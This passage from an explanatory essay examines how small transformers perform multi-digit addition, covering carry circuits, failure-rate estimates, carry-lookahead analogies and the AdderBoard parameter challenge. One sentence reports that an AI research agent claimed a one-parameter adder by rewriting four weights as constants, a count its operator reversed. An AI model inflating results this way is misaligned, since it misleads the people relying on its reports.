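Sums without carries cannot show what the two minor heads do. Better evidence comes from a second network, which Quirke and Barez trained from a different random start, with a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and with a plus sign in front of each answer. They removed each head in turn and recorded which answer digits the network then predicted less well. One head mattered for all six digits, another for every digit except the units, and the last for every digit except the units and tens. The three-column account predicts this pattern, because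 every digit depends on its own column, only the tens and above have a neighbour that can carry into them, and only the hundreds and above have a second column to their right.

### The lookup table and the leading digits

Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP layer combines the three heads' results by memorising the right answer digit for each possible combination. The first head's result has two possible values, the second's has three and the third's has ten, which makes 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 combinations. The layer is large enough to store such a table, but they say they have not proven by experiment that it does. *Official Repository for Understanding Integer Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2024), the project's code page, omits this caveat and describes the 60 combinations as if they were established.

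The MLP layer may not receive its input in such a neat form. If the heads mainly copy the codes for digits, as in Kruthoff's networks, the first head delivers something closer to "a 4 and a 5" than a finished "no carry", and the MLP layer has to compute the column's own carry as well as use it. The account would still be right about which columns matter, but wrong about where the network computes each sub-task.

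The method for the two leading digits is also unknown. At the "=" sign, the network uses all three heads, which is more than the method for the middle digits requires. Quirke and Barez assume that it uses the extra capacity to compute s_5 and s_4 in a better way, but say they have not worked out the details.

Quirke and Barez's published losses appear to support this assumption. Suppose the network saw only columns 4 and 3 when it predicted s_5. In 1 percent of random sums, both columns sum to 9, and the chance of a carry is then about one half. Even with perfectly calibrated probabilities, the average loss on this digit could not fall below 0.01 × log 2, or about 0.007. The same limit would apply to s_4 if the network saw only columns 3 and 2. They report a final loss below 0.001 for both digits.

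These figures are hard to trust, however. The highest loss in the same table, 0.046, is for the tens digit, where the method for the middle digits is always correct. Another table gives a lower loss for sums that need Use Sum 9 than for sums without carries, and Quirke and Barez call those values not very informative. They trained in batches of 64 sums, so if the final losses come from one batch or a few, they depend heavily on whether those batches included a difficult sum.

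### How often a short window fails

Counting errors on random sums is a better test, because the number of columns a method consults determines how often it should fail. A method that consults only the k columns to the right of a digit misses the carry into that digit when those k columns each sum to 9 and the next column to the right produces a carry on its own.

For k = 2 in a five-digit sum, the carry can start in the units, tens or hundreds. Each case has a probability of 0.0045 by the formula for cascades. No two cases can occur together, because one column would have to sum both to 9 and to 10 or more. The total probability is therefore 3 × 0.0045 = 0.0135, or 1.35 percent.

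For k = 1, a failure can start in any of four columns, with a probability of 0.045 each, which adds up to 18 percent. Two of these failures can occur in the same sum, and correcting for double counting lowers the figure to 17.4 percent.

| Columns consulted to the right | Carry that defeats the method | Failures in random five-digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any carry | 95.0% |
| 1 | passes through one 9 | 17.4% |
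| 2 | passes through two 9s in a row | 1.35% |
| 3 | passes through three 9s in a row | 0.09% |
| 4 | passes through four 9s in a row | 0.0045% |

These rates assume the method applies to every digit, including the two leading ones. If the network always got the leading digits right, a two-column window would fail only at s_3, in 0.45 percent of sums.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) measured a failure rate in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, later retitled *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. They trained a one-layer network to reproduce the earlier result. In the latest version of the paper, the network fails on 12,621 of a million sums, or 1.26 percent. The two-column window predicts 13,500 failures, the one-column window about 174,000 and the three-column window 900.

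The comparison depends on how Quirke and colleagues chose their test sums, but they report only that there were a million. For training, they altered 60 percent of the sums to include more difficult cases, mainly by changing digits so that some columns summed to 9, and left the other 40 percent random.

If the test sums came from the same mixture, a one-column method would fail on 17.4 percent of the random part, and those failures alone would be 7 percent of all the sums. The measured failure rate of 1.26 percent therefore rules out the one-column method in either case.

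The match with the two-column window is less certain, because it holds only if the test sums were uniformly random. On the training mixture, a two-column method would probably do much worse. It would fail on about 13 percent of all sums if each column in an altered sum had an even chance of being changed to 9. The paper does not confirm that the test sums were uniformly random, but that is the more natural reading, because the measured rate then agrees with a method that Quirke and Barez had already described for other reasons.

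### A description that does not fit the failure rate

Quirke and colleagues describe the one-layer network as using only the digits in each column and the carries those digits produce on their own. This is the one-column method, which the failure rate rules out. Their example is 555 + 446, with the wrong answer 0901 instead of 1001. A one-column method does produce 0901. With a two-column window, the network would carry into the hundreds column and miss only the leading 1, giving 0001.

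An earlier version of the paper contains both descriptions. It says that the network uses only the digits in each column and the carries those digits produce on their own, but also that the network could pass a carry "up to two digits across, but not more". The second description fits the failure rate. The example in that version, 144 + 56, doesn't show which description is right. The paper gives the correct answer as 210 and the typical wrong answer as 110. The correct answer is actually 200, which the two-column method would produce, while a one-column method would produce 100.

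The failure rate and the staggered effect of removing the heads both support the two-column account, and they are better evidence than a summary written for a paper about other networks. The fit is not perfect. In a million uniformly random sums, the expected number of failures is 13,500, give or take a hundred or so by chance, but the measured count is about 900 lower, so the network must get some sums right that the pseudocode gets wrong. The two leading digits are the obvious place to look for the difference, since nobody has worked out how the network computes them.

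The account also predicts more failures on longer numbers. If the window stays two columns wide, as the attention patterns suggest, longer numbers have more places where a cascade can extend beyond it. The failure rate on random sums should rise to about 3.6 percent for 10-digit numbers and 5.7 percent for 15-digit numbers. Quirke and Barez report a higher final loss for these sums (0.011 for 10 digits and 0.031 for 15, compared with 0.009 for five), but they don't report the failure rates needed to test the prediction.

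### Why more practice did not help

Quirke and Barez added extra cascades to the training data, so the failures probably don't come from the rarity of long cascades in random sums. By their count, 6 percent of the training cases needed Use Sum 9, but the network still didn't learn to handle the longer cascades. Their explanation is that such a small network lacks the resources to handle both ordinary carries and cascades accurately, so training favours the more common case.

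Quirke and colleagues tried to reduce the loss by adding even more cascades, but this only made training faster. Adding a fourth or fifth head to the single layer did not reduce the loss either, although more heads could in principle have widened the window by a column or two. A shortage of heads is therefore not the whole explanation.

They also replaced the "=" sign with the word "equals" to give the network more steps between the end of the question and the first digit of the answer. This made no difference either. The extra steps could not have helped as intended in a one-layer network, because such a network can't pass on anything it computes during them.

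A second layer removes this restriction because its heads can use the first layer's results from earlier positions. Two layers with two heads each were not enough. The smallest network that reduced the loss substantially had two layers with three heads each, and networks of that size can compute a carry that passes through all five columns before they output the first digit.

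## Resolving carries from left to right

In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) describe an algorithm that lets a network find every carry even though it writes the front digit first. They argue that all their accurate adders use it. The paper revises the study that measured the one-layer network's failure rate, and its latest version covers 46 models. The algorithm gives the same carries as column addition, but it can start with the higher columns because it can leave a column's carry undecided until a column further right determines it.

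### Undecided columns

Someone who adds from the left doesn't know the incoming carries but can still classify each column as carrying, not carrying, or undecided. A column is undecided only if its digits sum to 9. Quirke and colleagues call this classification TriCase.

They use a second operation, TriAdd, to combine neighbouring columns. TriAdd keeps the higher column's value unless that value is undecided, in which case it takes the lower column's value:

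| Higher column | Lower column: carry | Lower column: undecided | Lower column: no carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | carry | carry | carry |
| Undecided | carry | undecided | no carry |
| No carry | no carry | no carry | no carry |

Let t_i be the three-valued carry of column i, and let ∘ stand for TriAdd, with the higher column on the left. The incoming carry of column i is then

c_i = t_(i−1) ∘ t_(i−2) ∘ … ∘ t_0

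where "carry" means 1 and "no carry" means 0. If the result is still undecided, every column to the right sums to 9. Nothing arrives in the units, so there is no carry in that case. The result is the resolved carry. The last step is the same as in the school method, which adds c_i to the column digit and drops any ten.

For 555 + 448, the first question is whether the hundreds column carries, since that gives the digit at the front:

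| Column read | Sum of its digits | Its three-valued carry | Carry out of the hundreds so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 9 | undecided | undecided |
| Tens | 9 | undecided | undecided |
| Units | 13 | carry | carry |

The front digit is therefore 1. The hundreds column has a column digit of 9. The tens are undecided and the units carry, so the hundreds receive a one and the 9 becomes a 0. The tens digit becomes 0 in the same way, the units digit is 3, and the answer is 1003. For 555 + 443, the first two rows of the table would be the same, but the units would sum to 8, so the carry out of the hundreds would resolve to "no carry" and the answer would be 0998.

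### The same rule in computer hardware

TriAdd is associative, meaning that it gives the same result however the columns are grouped. For three neighbouring columns with values x, y and z from left to right, both (x ∘ y) ∘ z and x ∘ (y ∘ z) give the leftmost value that is not "undecided", or "undecided" if all three are. A network can therefore combine the hundreds with the thousands before it processes the units, or start with the units and tens. The columns must stay in order, though, because "carry" followed by "no carry" gives "carry", while the reverse gives "no carry".

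The 2025 text defines TriAdd slightly differently, so that two undecided columns give "no carry". That version is not associative and works only from the units leftwards. Someone who applied it to 555 + 448 from the left would conclude "no carry" after the tens and write 0 at the front.

Engineers have used the associative rule in adding circuits for decades. The simplest adding circuit, the ripple-carry adder, follows the school method, so each column waits for the carry from its neighbour. *Arithmetic Circuits*, a textbook chapter on adders and multipliers, points out that a column's two digits are ready long before its incoming carry. A carry-lookahead adder uses that time to sort columns into those that generate, kill or propagate a carry, which are the three values of the three-valued carry. A binary column propagates a carry when its digits sum to 1, the highest binary digit, just as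 a decimal column does when its digits sum to 9.

The chapter's table for combining two neighbouring columns is the TriAdd table with different labels. The chapter also covers sums in which every column propagates, such as 555 + 444 in decimal. It places an extra "kill" to the right of the units column to show that no carry arrives there, and proves that the final result can then never be "propagate".

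DeHon (2012) explains why the grouping makes no difference in *Arithmetic*, his university lecture slides. He treats each column as a function that turns an incoming carry into an outgoing one. A column that generates always returns 1, a column that kills always returns 0, and a column that propagates returns its input. Combining two columns means applying one function after the other, and function composition is associative.

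Brent and Kung (1982), in *A Regular Layout for Parallel Adders*, store the same information as two bits, g for "generates" and p for "propagates". They combine a higher column (g, p) with a lower column (g′, p′) as follows:

(g, p) ∘ (g′, p′) = (g or (p and g′), p and p′)

With "carry" coded as (1, 0), "undecided" as (0, 1) and "no carry" as (0, 0), the formula reproduces TriAdd. Brent and Kung prove that the formula's operation is associative, which lets their circuit work as a tree, combining neighbouring columns in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. For numbers with n binary digits, where n is a power of two, their adder takes 4 × log₂ n units of time, and a serial adder takes 2n − 1. For 8 digits, that is 12 units compared with 15, and for 64 digits, 24 compared with 127.

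The trained networks use the same signals and combining rule as these adders, but probably not the tree of pairwise combinations. Combining 13 columns in pairs takes four rounds, and a two-layer transformer has only two rounds to move information between positions before it writes the front digit, so in some rounds it must combine more than two columns at a time. An attention head can do this because it reads from many positions at once. Hardware designers sometimes do something similar, and DeHon mentions it as an option for small adders.

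### Failure rates with one and two layers

Quirke and colleagues trained 46 models, of which 16 only add, 7 only subtract and 23 do both. The addition-only models handle numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Twenty-nine models (13 addition-only, 2 subtraction-only and 14 mixed) failed fewer than 10 times per million questions on each operation they had learned. None of the 29 handles more than 13 digits. The paper's conclusion gives the threshold as 99.99 percent accuracy, but 34 models in its tables meet that looser standard.

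The effect of the second layer is clearest at five digits. The one-layer network failed on 12,621 sums per million. Two networks with two layers and three heads per layer, the smallest shape that worked, had no failures in a million sums. All three started from the same random seed, and one of the two-layer networks trained for half as many steps as the one-layer network (15,000 compared with 30,000), so longer training can't explain the difference. The true failure rate of the two-layer networks may not be zero, but with 95 percent confidence it is below 3.7 per million.

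For longer numbers, the failure rates are weaker evidence of how networks handle cascades. If the test sums were random, a million five-digit sums would include about 45 in which a carry passes through four 9s, so a network without failures must handle this case. A million random 13-digit sums would include only about three carries through six or more 9s, and probably none through seven. A 13-digit network could fail on every longer cascade without affecting its measured failure rate.

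The same problem arises in training. A carry passes from the units through all the other columns in only about one in two trillion random 13-digit sums, far too rarely for a network to learn from. Quirke and colleagues tried to correct this by altering 60 percent of the training sums to include more 9s. If they changed each column with probability one half, a carry through every column would appear in about one training sum in 10,000, or roughly 330 times in the 3.2 million sums of the 13-digit run. The second layer and the altered sums probably both matter. The one-layer network failed even with altered sums, but Quirke and colleagues do not report a two-layer network trained only on random sums.

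### The steps in a five-digit adder

Quirke and colleagues worked out the algorithm on a five-digit adder with two layers, after two earlier hypotheses had failed. This network uses 36 nodes, compared with 21 in the one-layer network. A node is one attention head or one MLP layer at one position. Their map divides the work as follows:

| Position | What the network computes there | Digit it writes next |
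|---|---|---|
| Hundreds digit of the second number | three-valued carry of the hundreds | none |
| Tens digit of the second number | three-valued carry of the tens | none |
| Units digit of the second number | carry out of the tens, from the tens and units together | none |
| "=" | carry out of the thousands, then out of the ten-thousands | s_5 |
| s_5 | column digit of column 4 and c_4 | s_4 |
| s_4 | column digit of column 3 and c_3 | s_3 |
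| s_3 | column digit of column 2 and c_2 | s_2 |
| s_2 | column digit of column 1 and the own carry of the units | s_1 |
| s_1 | column digit of column 0 | s_0 |

The network starts computing before it has processed the whole question. When it processes the hundreds digit of the second number, it has both hundreds digits and can classify that column, while a pupil doing column addition would have to wait for the units.

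However, the networks follow a left-to-right order only loosely. The five-digit network does not classify the two highest columns until the "=" sign. In a six-digit adder that writes a plus sign before each answer, the network classifies the hundreds and tens at one position, the thousands at the next, the units at the "=" sign and the two highest columns at the plus sign. Quirke and colleagues call this order semi-random. Since TriAdd is associative, a network can classify the columns in almost any order, as long as it has the values it needs before it writes each digit.

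The timing of the carries also differs from the school method. A pupil uses each carry once, in the next column, and can then forget it. In this map, the network recomputes several carries when it reaches the digits that depend on them, although in principle it could resolve every carry while computing the front digit and keep the results.

The network computes the correct carry out of the tens at the units digit of the second number. Activation patching showed that, at the hundreds digit, it classifies the tens again from their two digits and relies on the earlier value only when the two results differ. They differ when the tens sum to 9 and the units carry, which happens in 4.5 percent of random sums. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the network learned the simple check of the tens early in training and added the correction later. If so, the network still uses its early method of looking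 only at the neighbouring column, but now corrects the mistakes that method would cause.

Other experiments are consistent with the map. Principal component plots for four of the heads show one cluster for each value of the three-valued carry. When Quirke and colleagues removed the head that helps to compute the carry out of the tens, the hundreds digit and all higher digits became less accurate, but the tens and units digits did not. This is the expected pattern, since a carry out of the tens can affect only the hundreds and above. But they built the map from results like these and adjusted it until it fitted, so the agreement is not an independent test. They also ran the algorithm as an ordinary computer program on a million sums without an error, which confirms that it adds correctly but is not evidence that the network uses it.

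In some places, the plots are ambiguous. At the units digit of the second number, the clusters could represent either two values or three, and the algorithm would work with either after small changes.

The map can't be right in assigning the carry out of the thousands to a first-layer head at the "=" sign. The formula for that carry uses values that the first layer computes at earlier positions, and, as in the one-layer network, a first-layer head can't read those values. They can be combined only from the second layer onward, and Quirke and colleagues later found the resolved carry in the second layer when they probed other models.

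### Switching a single carry

In the latest version of the paper, Quirke and colleagues test the resolved carry more directly, using activation patching on four models. These are a six-digit and an eight-digit adder, and a six-digit and an eight-digit mixed model.

The tests depend on an answer digit's deciding column, which is the nearest column to its right whose two digits don't sum to 9. In 2555 + 1448 = 4003, the hundreds and tens both sum to 9, so the units column decides whether the thousands digit is 3 or 4. Changing 1448 to 1443 removes the carry from the units and gives a second sum, 2555 + 1443 = 3998. If the algorithm is right and a researcher copies the signal for the carry into the thousands from the second sum into the first, the network should answer 3003, which is wrong for both sums. In the four models, switching the deciding carry changed only the digit that depended on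 it, as predicted.

This is strong evidence that the networks use a resolved carry. Changing only one digit is weaker evidence when the patch is at an answer position, because the components there normally affect only the digit the network is about to write.

Quirke and colleagues compared these patches with matched controls. In each control, the saved value comes from a sum with the same deciding carry, such as 2555 + 1447 = 4002, so patching it in should leave the thousands digit unchanged.

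Edge patching tests a single connection by replacing a component's output for only one of the later components that read it, whereas ordinary patching replaces it for all of them. Quirke and colleagues used edge patching on the connections into the final MLP layer, which combines the carry with the column digit. They found connections that specifically transmit the deciding carry, but also found that the same information arrives by more than one route. Patching one route may therefore have little effect even if the network uses that route.

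They also examined how the final MLP layer responds to inputs between "no carry" and "carry". Its output jumps from one result to the other instead of changing gradually, which suggests that the layer treats the resolved carry as a yes-or-no signal, as column addition requires. A jump in the written digit alone would be weak evidence of this, because the network always writes the top-scoring token, so even a smooth change in the scores eventually changes the digit suddenly. Quirke and colleagues report the jump in the layer's output for adders of five sizes, from 5 to 13 digits, and for mixed models.

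A step-like response in the final layer does not show that the layer adds one to a column digit, because selecting between two candidate digits would produce the same kind of response. DeHon describes adders that prepare both possible results in advance and select one when the carry arrives, and a network could do the same.

The least certain part of the algorithm is how the network combines the three-valued carries. To find the carry into the thousands in 2555 + 1448, the network has to skip the undecided tens and hundreds columns and use the units. A head could do this by attending to the units column only when the two columns in between each sum to 9, or the network could collect all three values and combine them in an MLP layer. Quirke and colleagues show that the resolved carry reaches the final layer and affects the answer, but they do not show that any single head selects the deciding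 column. TriAdd therefore correctly describes what the network computes from the three-valued carries, but how it does so remains unknown.

The mixed models subtract using many of the same components they use to add. In subtraction, a column always borrows if its upper digit is smaller than its lower digit and never borrows if it is larger. If the digits are equal, the column borrows only when the column to its right does. In one mixed model that started with an adder's weights, 42 of the 48 inherited nodes were used for addition, 40 for subtraction with a positive answer and 29 for subtraction with a negative answer, so many had more than one use. All three kinds of question also use the same final combining layer. In the six-digit mixed model, three heads together deliver the borrow. Patching all three changed the answer digit every time, while patching only one had almost no effect. Matched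 controls never changed the digit. In the eight-digit mixed model, a single head is mostly responsible for delivering the borrow.

### What the accurate models have in common

The evidence for the other accurate models is less direct. Quirke and colleagues used an automated search to find nodes that read the right digits at a suitable position, then tested whether removing those nodes harmed the expected answer digits. They found the same basic parts in every accurate adder, a column digit and a three-valued carry for each column, so the first five-digit network was probably not a special case. But a search for the parts of one algorithm can easily miss another method that works alongside it, and the maps become less detailed as the models get larger. There were also few independent attempts, since six digits is the only size at which adders started from different random seeds.

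The head that classifies a particular column may differ between models. Two heads at the same position sometimes share a task, as they do in the six-digit adder when finding most of the column digits. The plots always show three clusters, though the clusters' shapes vary between models.

Some models also compute own carries that the algorithm doesn't need. The three-valued carry already contains this information, because a column has an own carry exactly when its value is "carry". The six-digit adder computes own carries for five of its six columns and classifies the tens twice. Ordinary training does not penalise this redundancy if the network's answers are right.

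This duplication makes ablation harder to interpret. Removing all the nodes that do the same job does more damage than removing any one of them, and the gap grows as the numbers lengthen from 5 digits to 13. Quirke and colleagues take this as a sign that the redundancy is part of how the networks work, not just spare capacity in models that are too large for short sums. The redundancy is also why ablating one node at a time missed the heads that deliver the borrow.

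Linear probes find the resolved carry at the position where the network produces the answer digit, after a lag of two tokens in the five- and six-digit models and three in the eight-digit models. Quirke and colleagues call this lazy propagation. The carries therefore seem to become explicit only when they are needed, which is closer to the repeated work in the five-digit map than to resolving every carry once at the start.

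With ten or more digits, the source of the carry becomes difficult to trace. The vectors for sums with and without a carry lie closer together, so a probe separates them less reliably. Quirke and colleagues think the algorithm is unchanged but the signal is compressed, as it would be if the network stored the columns in a place-value code. The final layer's step-like response is still evidence that these larger adders resolve the carry, but nobody has identified the components that do so.

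## Addition without a separate carry step

A network can also find the incoming carry without classifying any column, by adding up all the lower columns as a single number and checking whether that number is large enough to produce a carry.

To find the carry into column i, cut both numbers down to the columns below i. Each is then less than 10^i, so together they come to less than 2 × 10^i. A carry arrives in column i exactly when their total reaches 10^i. Dividing by 10^i gives the rule:

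c_i = 1 if the sum of (a_j + b_j) × 10^(j−i) over all columns j below i is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

The column next to column i therefore counts for a tenth of its digit sum, the one after that for a hundredth, and so on. The weighted total is a place-value sum, and the carry depends only on whether it reaches the threshold of 1. For the carry into the thousands, some three-digit examples are:

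| Sum | Digit sums of hundreds, tens, units | Place-value sum | Carry into the thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 555 + 448 | 9, 9, 13 | 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.013 = 1.003 | 1 |
| 555 + 445 | 9, 9, 10 | 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.010 = 1.000 | 1 |
| 555 + 444 | 9, 9, 9 | 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 = 0.999 | 0 |
| 500 + 500 | 10, 0, 0 | 1.0 + 0 + 0 = 1.000 | 1 |
| 499 + 499 | 8, 18, 18 | 0.8 + 0.18 + 0.018 = 0.998 | 0 |

Cascades need no special treatment, but each further 9 in a cascade requires ten times the precision, because with i lower columns the smallest total that carries and the largest that doesn't are 10^(−i) apart. With three lower columns, for example, the gap is 0.001.

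The last two rows are hard for a different reason. Whatever the tens and units contain, the hundreds column carries in 500 + 500 and doesn't carry in 499 + 499. A network that classifies columns could get both cases right from the hundreds digits alone. For a network that uses a threshold, both sums are about as close to the threshold as the long cascades are.

A place-value sum over only the nearest two columns reaches 1 in exactly the cases where Quirke and Barez's pseudocode adds a carry. The errors of their one-layer network therefore fit this two-column sum as well as separate checks for carries and 9s.

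An attention head could form such a sum quite easily. The weight a head gives to a position grows exponentially with the position's attention score, so if the score falls by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) per column, the weight falls tenfold. The head would then need to copy a number representing the size of each digit.

### The AdderBoard challenge

Some of the clearest examples of this method come from AdderBoard, a 2026 public challenge maintained by Dimitris Papailiopoulos. The aim is to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 percent accuracy. Size is measured in parameters, the numerical values that define the network. Papailiopoulos began by giving the task to two AI coding agents. Codex produced a network with 1,644 parameters, and Claude Code produced one with 6,080. Quirke and colleagues report that their own networks have about 10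 million.

Each entry must contain at least one self-attention layer and write its answer one token at a time. The program around the network must be generic, so it can't pair up digits or keep track of carries itself. Entrants may choose the input format, including reversed digits, as long as it is fixed and doesn't contain the answer. Papailiopoulos lists trained entries separately from hand-set entries, whose designers work out the weights themselves. A hand-set entry proves that a transformer of that size can add, but not that training would produce those weights.

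The test consists of 10,000 random sums and ten special cases, which include the longest possible carry chains. Meeting the 99 percent requirement is weak evidence that a network handles cascades. By the counting argument used for the one-layer network, a method that consults only three columns to the right of each digit fails on 0.3 percent of random ten-digit sums, so it would pass. A perfect score is stronger evidence, because that method should fail about 30 times. But for a method that consults five columns, the expected number of failures is only 0.2, so the evidence for longer cascades comes almost entirely from the ten special cases.

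In mid-April 2026, the smallest hand-set entry on the board had 10 parameters and the smallest trained entry had 62. Elsewhere, *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained network with 57 parameters, and *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports a design with five. An AI research agent produced the five-parameter design in eight minutes, and it passed all 10,010 tests.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as a parameter. AdderBoard counts a value once even if the network uses it in several places, and leaves out fixed wave-shaped position codes. Ganesan's agent later claimed to have reached one parameter, but it had only rewritten four weights as constants in the program. Ganesan restored the count to five, and gives the previous record as 10 under strict counting or a disputed 6. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets a stricter rule for a similar contest, counting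 frozen parameters and most stored constants.

### A hand-set adder that never carries

*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains a two-layer design that AdderBoard lists under the name alexlitz, with 36 parameters. The design writes the answer's digits in the usual order and pads shorter numbers with leading zeros. It never computes a column digit or a carry.

The code for each digit includes the digit's value as a number. In the first layer, an attention head gives each position a power of ten. The head uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. The slope is set so that attention to the most recent start marker, plus sign or equals sign falls tenfold with each step away from it. The first digit of each number therefore gets the largest power of ten, and each later power is a tenth of the one before. The layer then multiplies each digit by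 its power of ten.

The second layer combines the results from all positions. Digits of the two numbers count as positive and answer digits already written count as negative, so the total is the part of the answer that the network still has to write. Attention can only produce averages, because its weights add up to 1, so the design compares the average with values divided by the same number of positions.

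To choose the next digit, the network compares the remaining total with ten candidates, one for each digit d. Each candidate is d + 0.5, multiplied by the current power of ten, and the closest one wins. For 555 + 448, written with four answer digits, this works as follows:

| Answer place | Remaining total | Two closest candidates | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 1003 | 500 for a 0, 1500 for a 1 | 1 |
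| Hundreds | 3 | 50 for a 0, 150 for a 1 | 0 |
| Tens | 3 | 5 for a 0, 15 for a 1 | 0 |
| Units | 3 | 2.5 for a 2, 3.5 for a 3 | 3 |

In the first row, 1003 is 497 away from 1500 and 503 away from 500. For 555 + 444, the remaining total would be 999, which is slightly closer to 500, so the network would write 0. At the units, the remaining total is a whole digit, exactly halfway between two candidates, so the design has to round up.

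The front digit is no harder to compute here than any other, although it causes a lot of trouble for a method that passes carries from the right. The network needs high precision because it has to hold an eleven-digit total in one value. The 32-bit numbers normally used in training hold only about seven decimal digits, so the design uses 64-bit numbers. Its creator doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn this design, partly because the very large output scores would make training unstable, but suspects that training could find something similar.

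Papailiopoulos says addition requires lining up digits, adding each pair, and passing on carries. The 36-parameter design shows that the last two needn't be separate steps. But it isn't typical of the small entries, many of which include a part for detecting carries. Ganesan's design, for instance, has a carry gate and gets information about earlier carries from the answer digits it has already written.

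The parameter count of the 36-parameter design also depends on convention. Its code, *TinyAdder*, includes a version counted at 95 parameters, which includes every nonzero weight. Leaving out weights that only copy a value gives 36. A more aggressive version has nine, which the designer admits stretches the rules.

### Small networks that learned to add

Zarechnev's 57-parameter network learned from random starting weights. It has one layer, one attention head and an MLP with two hidden units, and it writes the units digit first. It answered all 10,010 test sums correctly. Quirke and Barez's one-layer network, which was much larger and wrote the highest digit first, failed on sums with long chains of carries.

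Zarechnev reached this size by shrinking a 242-parameter network in twelve steps. Most of the reduction came from shorter vectors, simpler weight matrices and formulas that replaced learned tables of codes, and a smaller part came from sharing weights between components. The write-up compares the result with hand-set designs of 36 to 40 parameters and concludes that learning takes about 1.4 times as many parameters as necessary. The ratio to the 10-parameter entry on the board is nearly six.

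Zarechnev considers the change to the training data the most important one. Early in training, 80 percent of the sums involved many carries, and this share then fell to zero on a fixed schedule. An earlier schedule used a smaller share and removed the carry-heavy sums whenever accuracy was high. Accuracy then dropped, the sums came back, and the cycle repeated. According to Zarechnev, the new schedule raised the proportion of random starts that learned to add from about 10 percent to 100 percent.

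That claim rests on few runs. About one start in ten succeeded with the old schedule at 75 parameters, and all three succeeded with the new one at 74. If the true success rate were 10 percent, three successes out of three would happen only once in a thousand tries, so the improvement is probably real. But a true rate of 37 percent would produce the same result one time in twenty. The two sets of runs also differ in the share of carry-heavy sums, the schedule and the network. For the 57-parameter network, Zarechnev lists one successful start and no success rate. On the project's code page, Zarechnev, who posts as evindor, calls the write-up a weekend project and not a real scientific paper.

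How the network handles carries is less clear than how well it adds. The introduction to *MicroAdder* attributes its success to carry lookahead, arguing that the network can't use the lower answer digits because it hasn't written them yet. That would be true in plain order, but a network that writes the units first has all the lower digits available. It can compute whether the previous column carried by checking whether the digit written there is less than that column's digit sum. For example, after 7 + 5 it will have written a 2 or a 3, both less than 12.

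Later in the same write-up, Zarechnev says that the 57-parameter network passes carries along through its own output. This seems more likely, since the network got the longest carry chains right and has only two hidden units, but Zarechnev reports no ablation or patching to confirm it. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, an interactive page about the previous version, proposes that attention averages the codes of two digits and that the two hidden units detect whether the digits sum to ten or more. This describes how a column's own digits produce a carry, but not how a carry cascades through several columns. Networks with one hidden unit failed to learn the task, which shows that the second unit helps but not what it does.

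Liu's *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* provides stronger evidence for a learned place-value sum. Liu replaced attention with short convolutions, which combine each position with its neighbours using fixed weights. The network receives the two digits of a column together, as numbers rather than tokens.

Liu began with a construction on paper. The convolution gives weight 1 to the current column, 0.1 to the next column on the right and 0.01 to the one after that. For the hundreds column in 555 + 448, this gives 9 + 0.9 + 0.13 = 10.03. Rounding down gives 10, and its last digit, 0, is the correct hundreds digit. The MLP layer therefore only has to learn a sawtooth function, which rises to 10 and drops back to 0.

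This construction fails only when a carry comes from more than two columns away, so Liu expects it to be 99.5 percent accurate. That figure is for a single answer digit, which fails at a rate of 0.45 × 0.1² = 0.45 percent. A ten-digit sum has eight places where this can happen, so about 3.6 percent of complete answers would be wrong, too many for AdderBoard. The trained network has two convolution blocks, which can extend its reach to four columns and would reduce the expected share of wrong answers to about 0.03 percent.

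After training, the weights in the first block were close to the construction. The two digits of a column had similar weights, and the weights of neighbouring columns were roughly in the ratio 1:10:100. With a factor of ten between columns, two sets of column sums give the same total exactly when they represent the same number. For example, a column that sums to 8 beside one that sums to 10 gives the same total as a 9 beside a 0. A network that needed the lower column's own carry would have to distinguish these cases, because only the first has a carry.

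Liu doesn't test what the later parts of the network do with this total, so the threshold step remains an assumption. Liu admits that the choice of architecture also favoured the result. A convolution can learn fixed weights for neighbouring columns more directly than attention can, and the network doesn't have to learn the values of digits supplied as numbers. The experiment shows that training can find an approximate place-value sum under these conditions, but the network is not a standard transformer.

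### Place values in the two- and three-layer networks

The accurate networks that Quirke and colleagues studied might also use a threshold, since some of their results fit this reading. The separation between sums with and without a carry shrinks in networks for 10 to 13 digits, which they describe as consistent with a place-value code. A threshold would also produce the step-like response of the final MLP layer. Even their patching results fit. In 2555 + 1448, the place-value sum for the carry into the thousands is 1.003. Replacing 1448 with 1443 lowers it to 0.998 and removes the carry, while replacing it with 1447 gives 1.002 and changes nothing.

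Other results favour separate columns. The plots of individual heads show three groups, one for each value of the three-valued carry. A pure place-value code would instead have a scale of 19 possible digit sums. Activation patching in the six- and eight-digit networks also indicates that they compute each column's own carry early, as a yes-or-no value.

Precision is another problem for the pure version. Quirke and colleagues give 5555555555 + 4444444448 as an example of the cascades their networks solve. The place-value sum at the front digit is 1.0000000003 for this problem and 0.9999999999 for 5555555555 + 4444444444, which doesn't carry. Both round to 1 as 32-bit numbers. A network in 32-bit precision that gets both right must therefore spread the total over several values or use a different encoding.

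One such code combines the two methods. Subtracting 9 from every column sum turns the rule into a comparison with zero:

c_i = 1 if the sum of (a_j + b_j − 9) × 10^(j−i) over all columns j below i is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise

Columns that sum to 9 now contribute nothing. Replacing each positive difference with +1 and each negative difference with −1 gives the three-valued carries, where +1 means a certain carry, 0 means undecided and −1 means certainly no carry. The weights then only need to halve from one column to the next. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the nearest decided column outweighs everything to its right, because 1/2 is greater than 1/4 + 1/8. The smallest gap for ten columns is 1/1024, about the same as for three columns in the decimal version.

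A network could therefore classify each column and still resolve a cascade with a weighted sum and a threshold. This would explain the three groups, the step-like response and the shrinking separation. But it is an inference from published results, and Quirke and colleagues don't test it.

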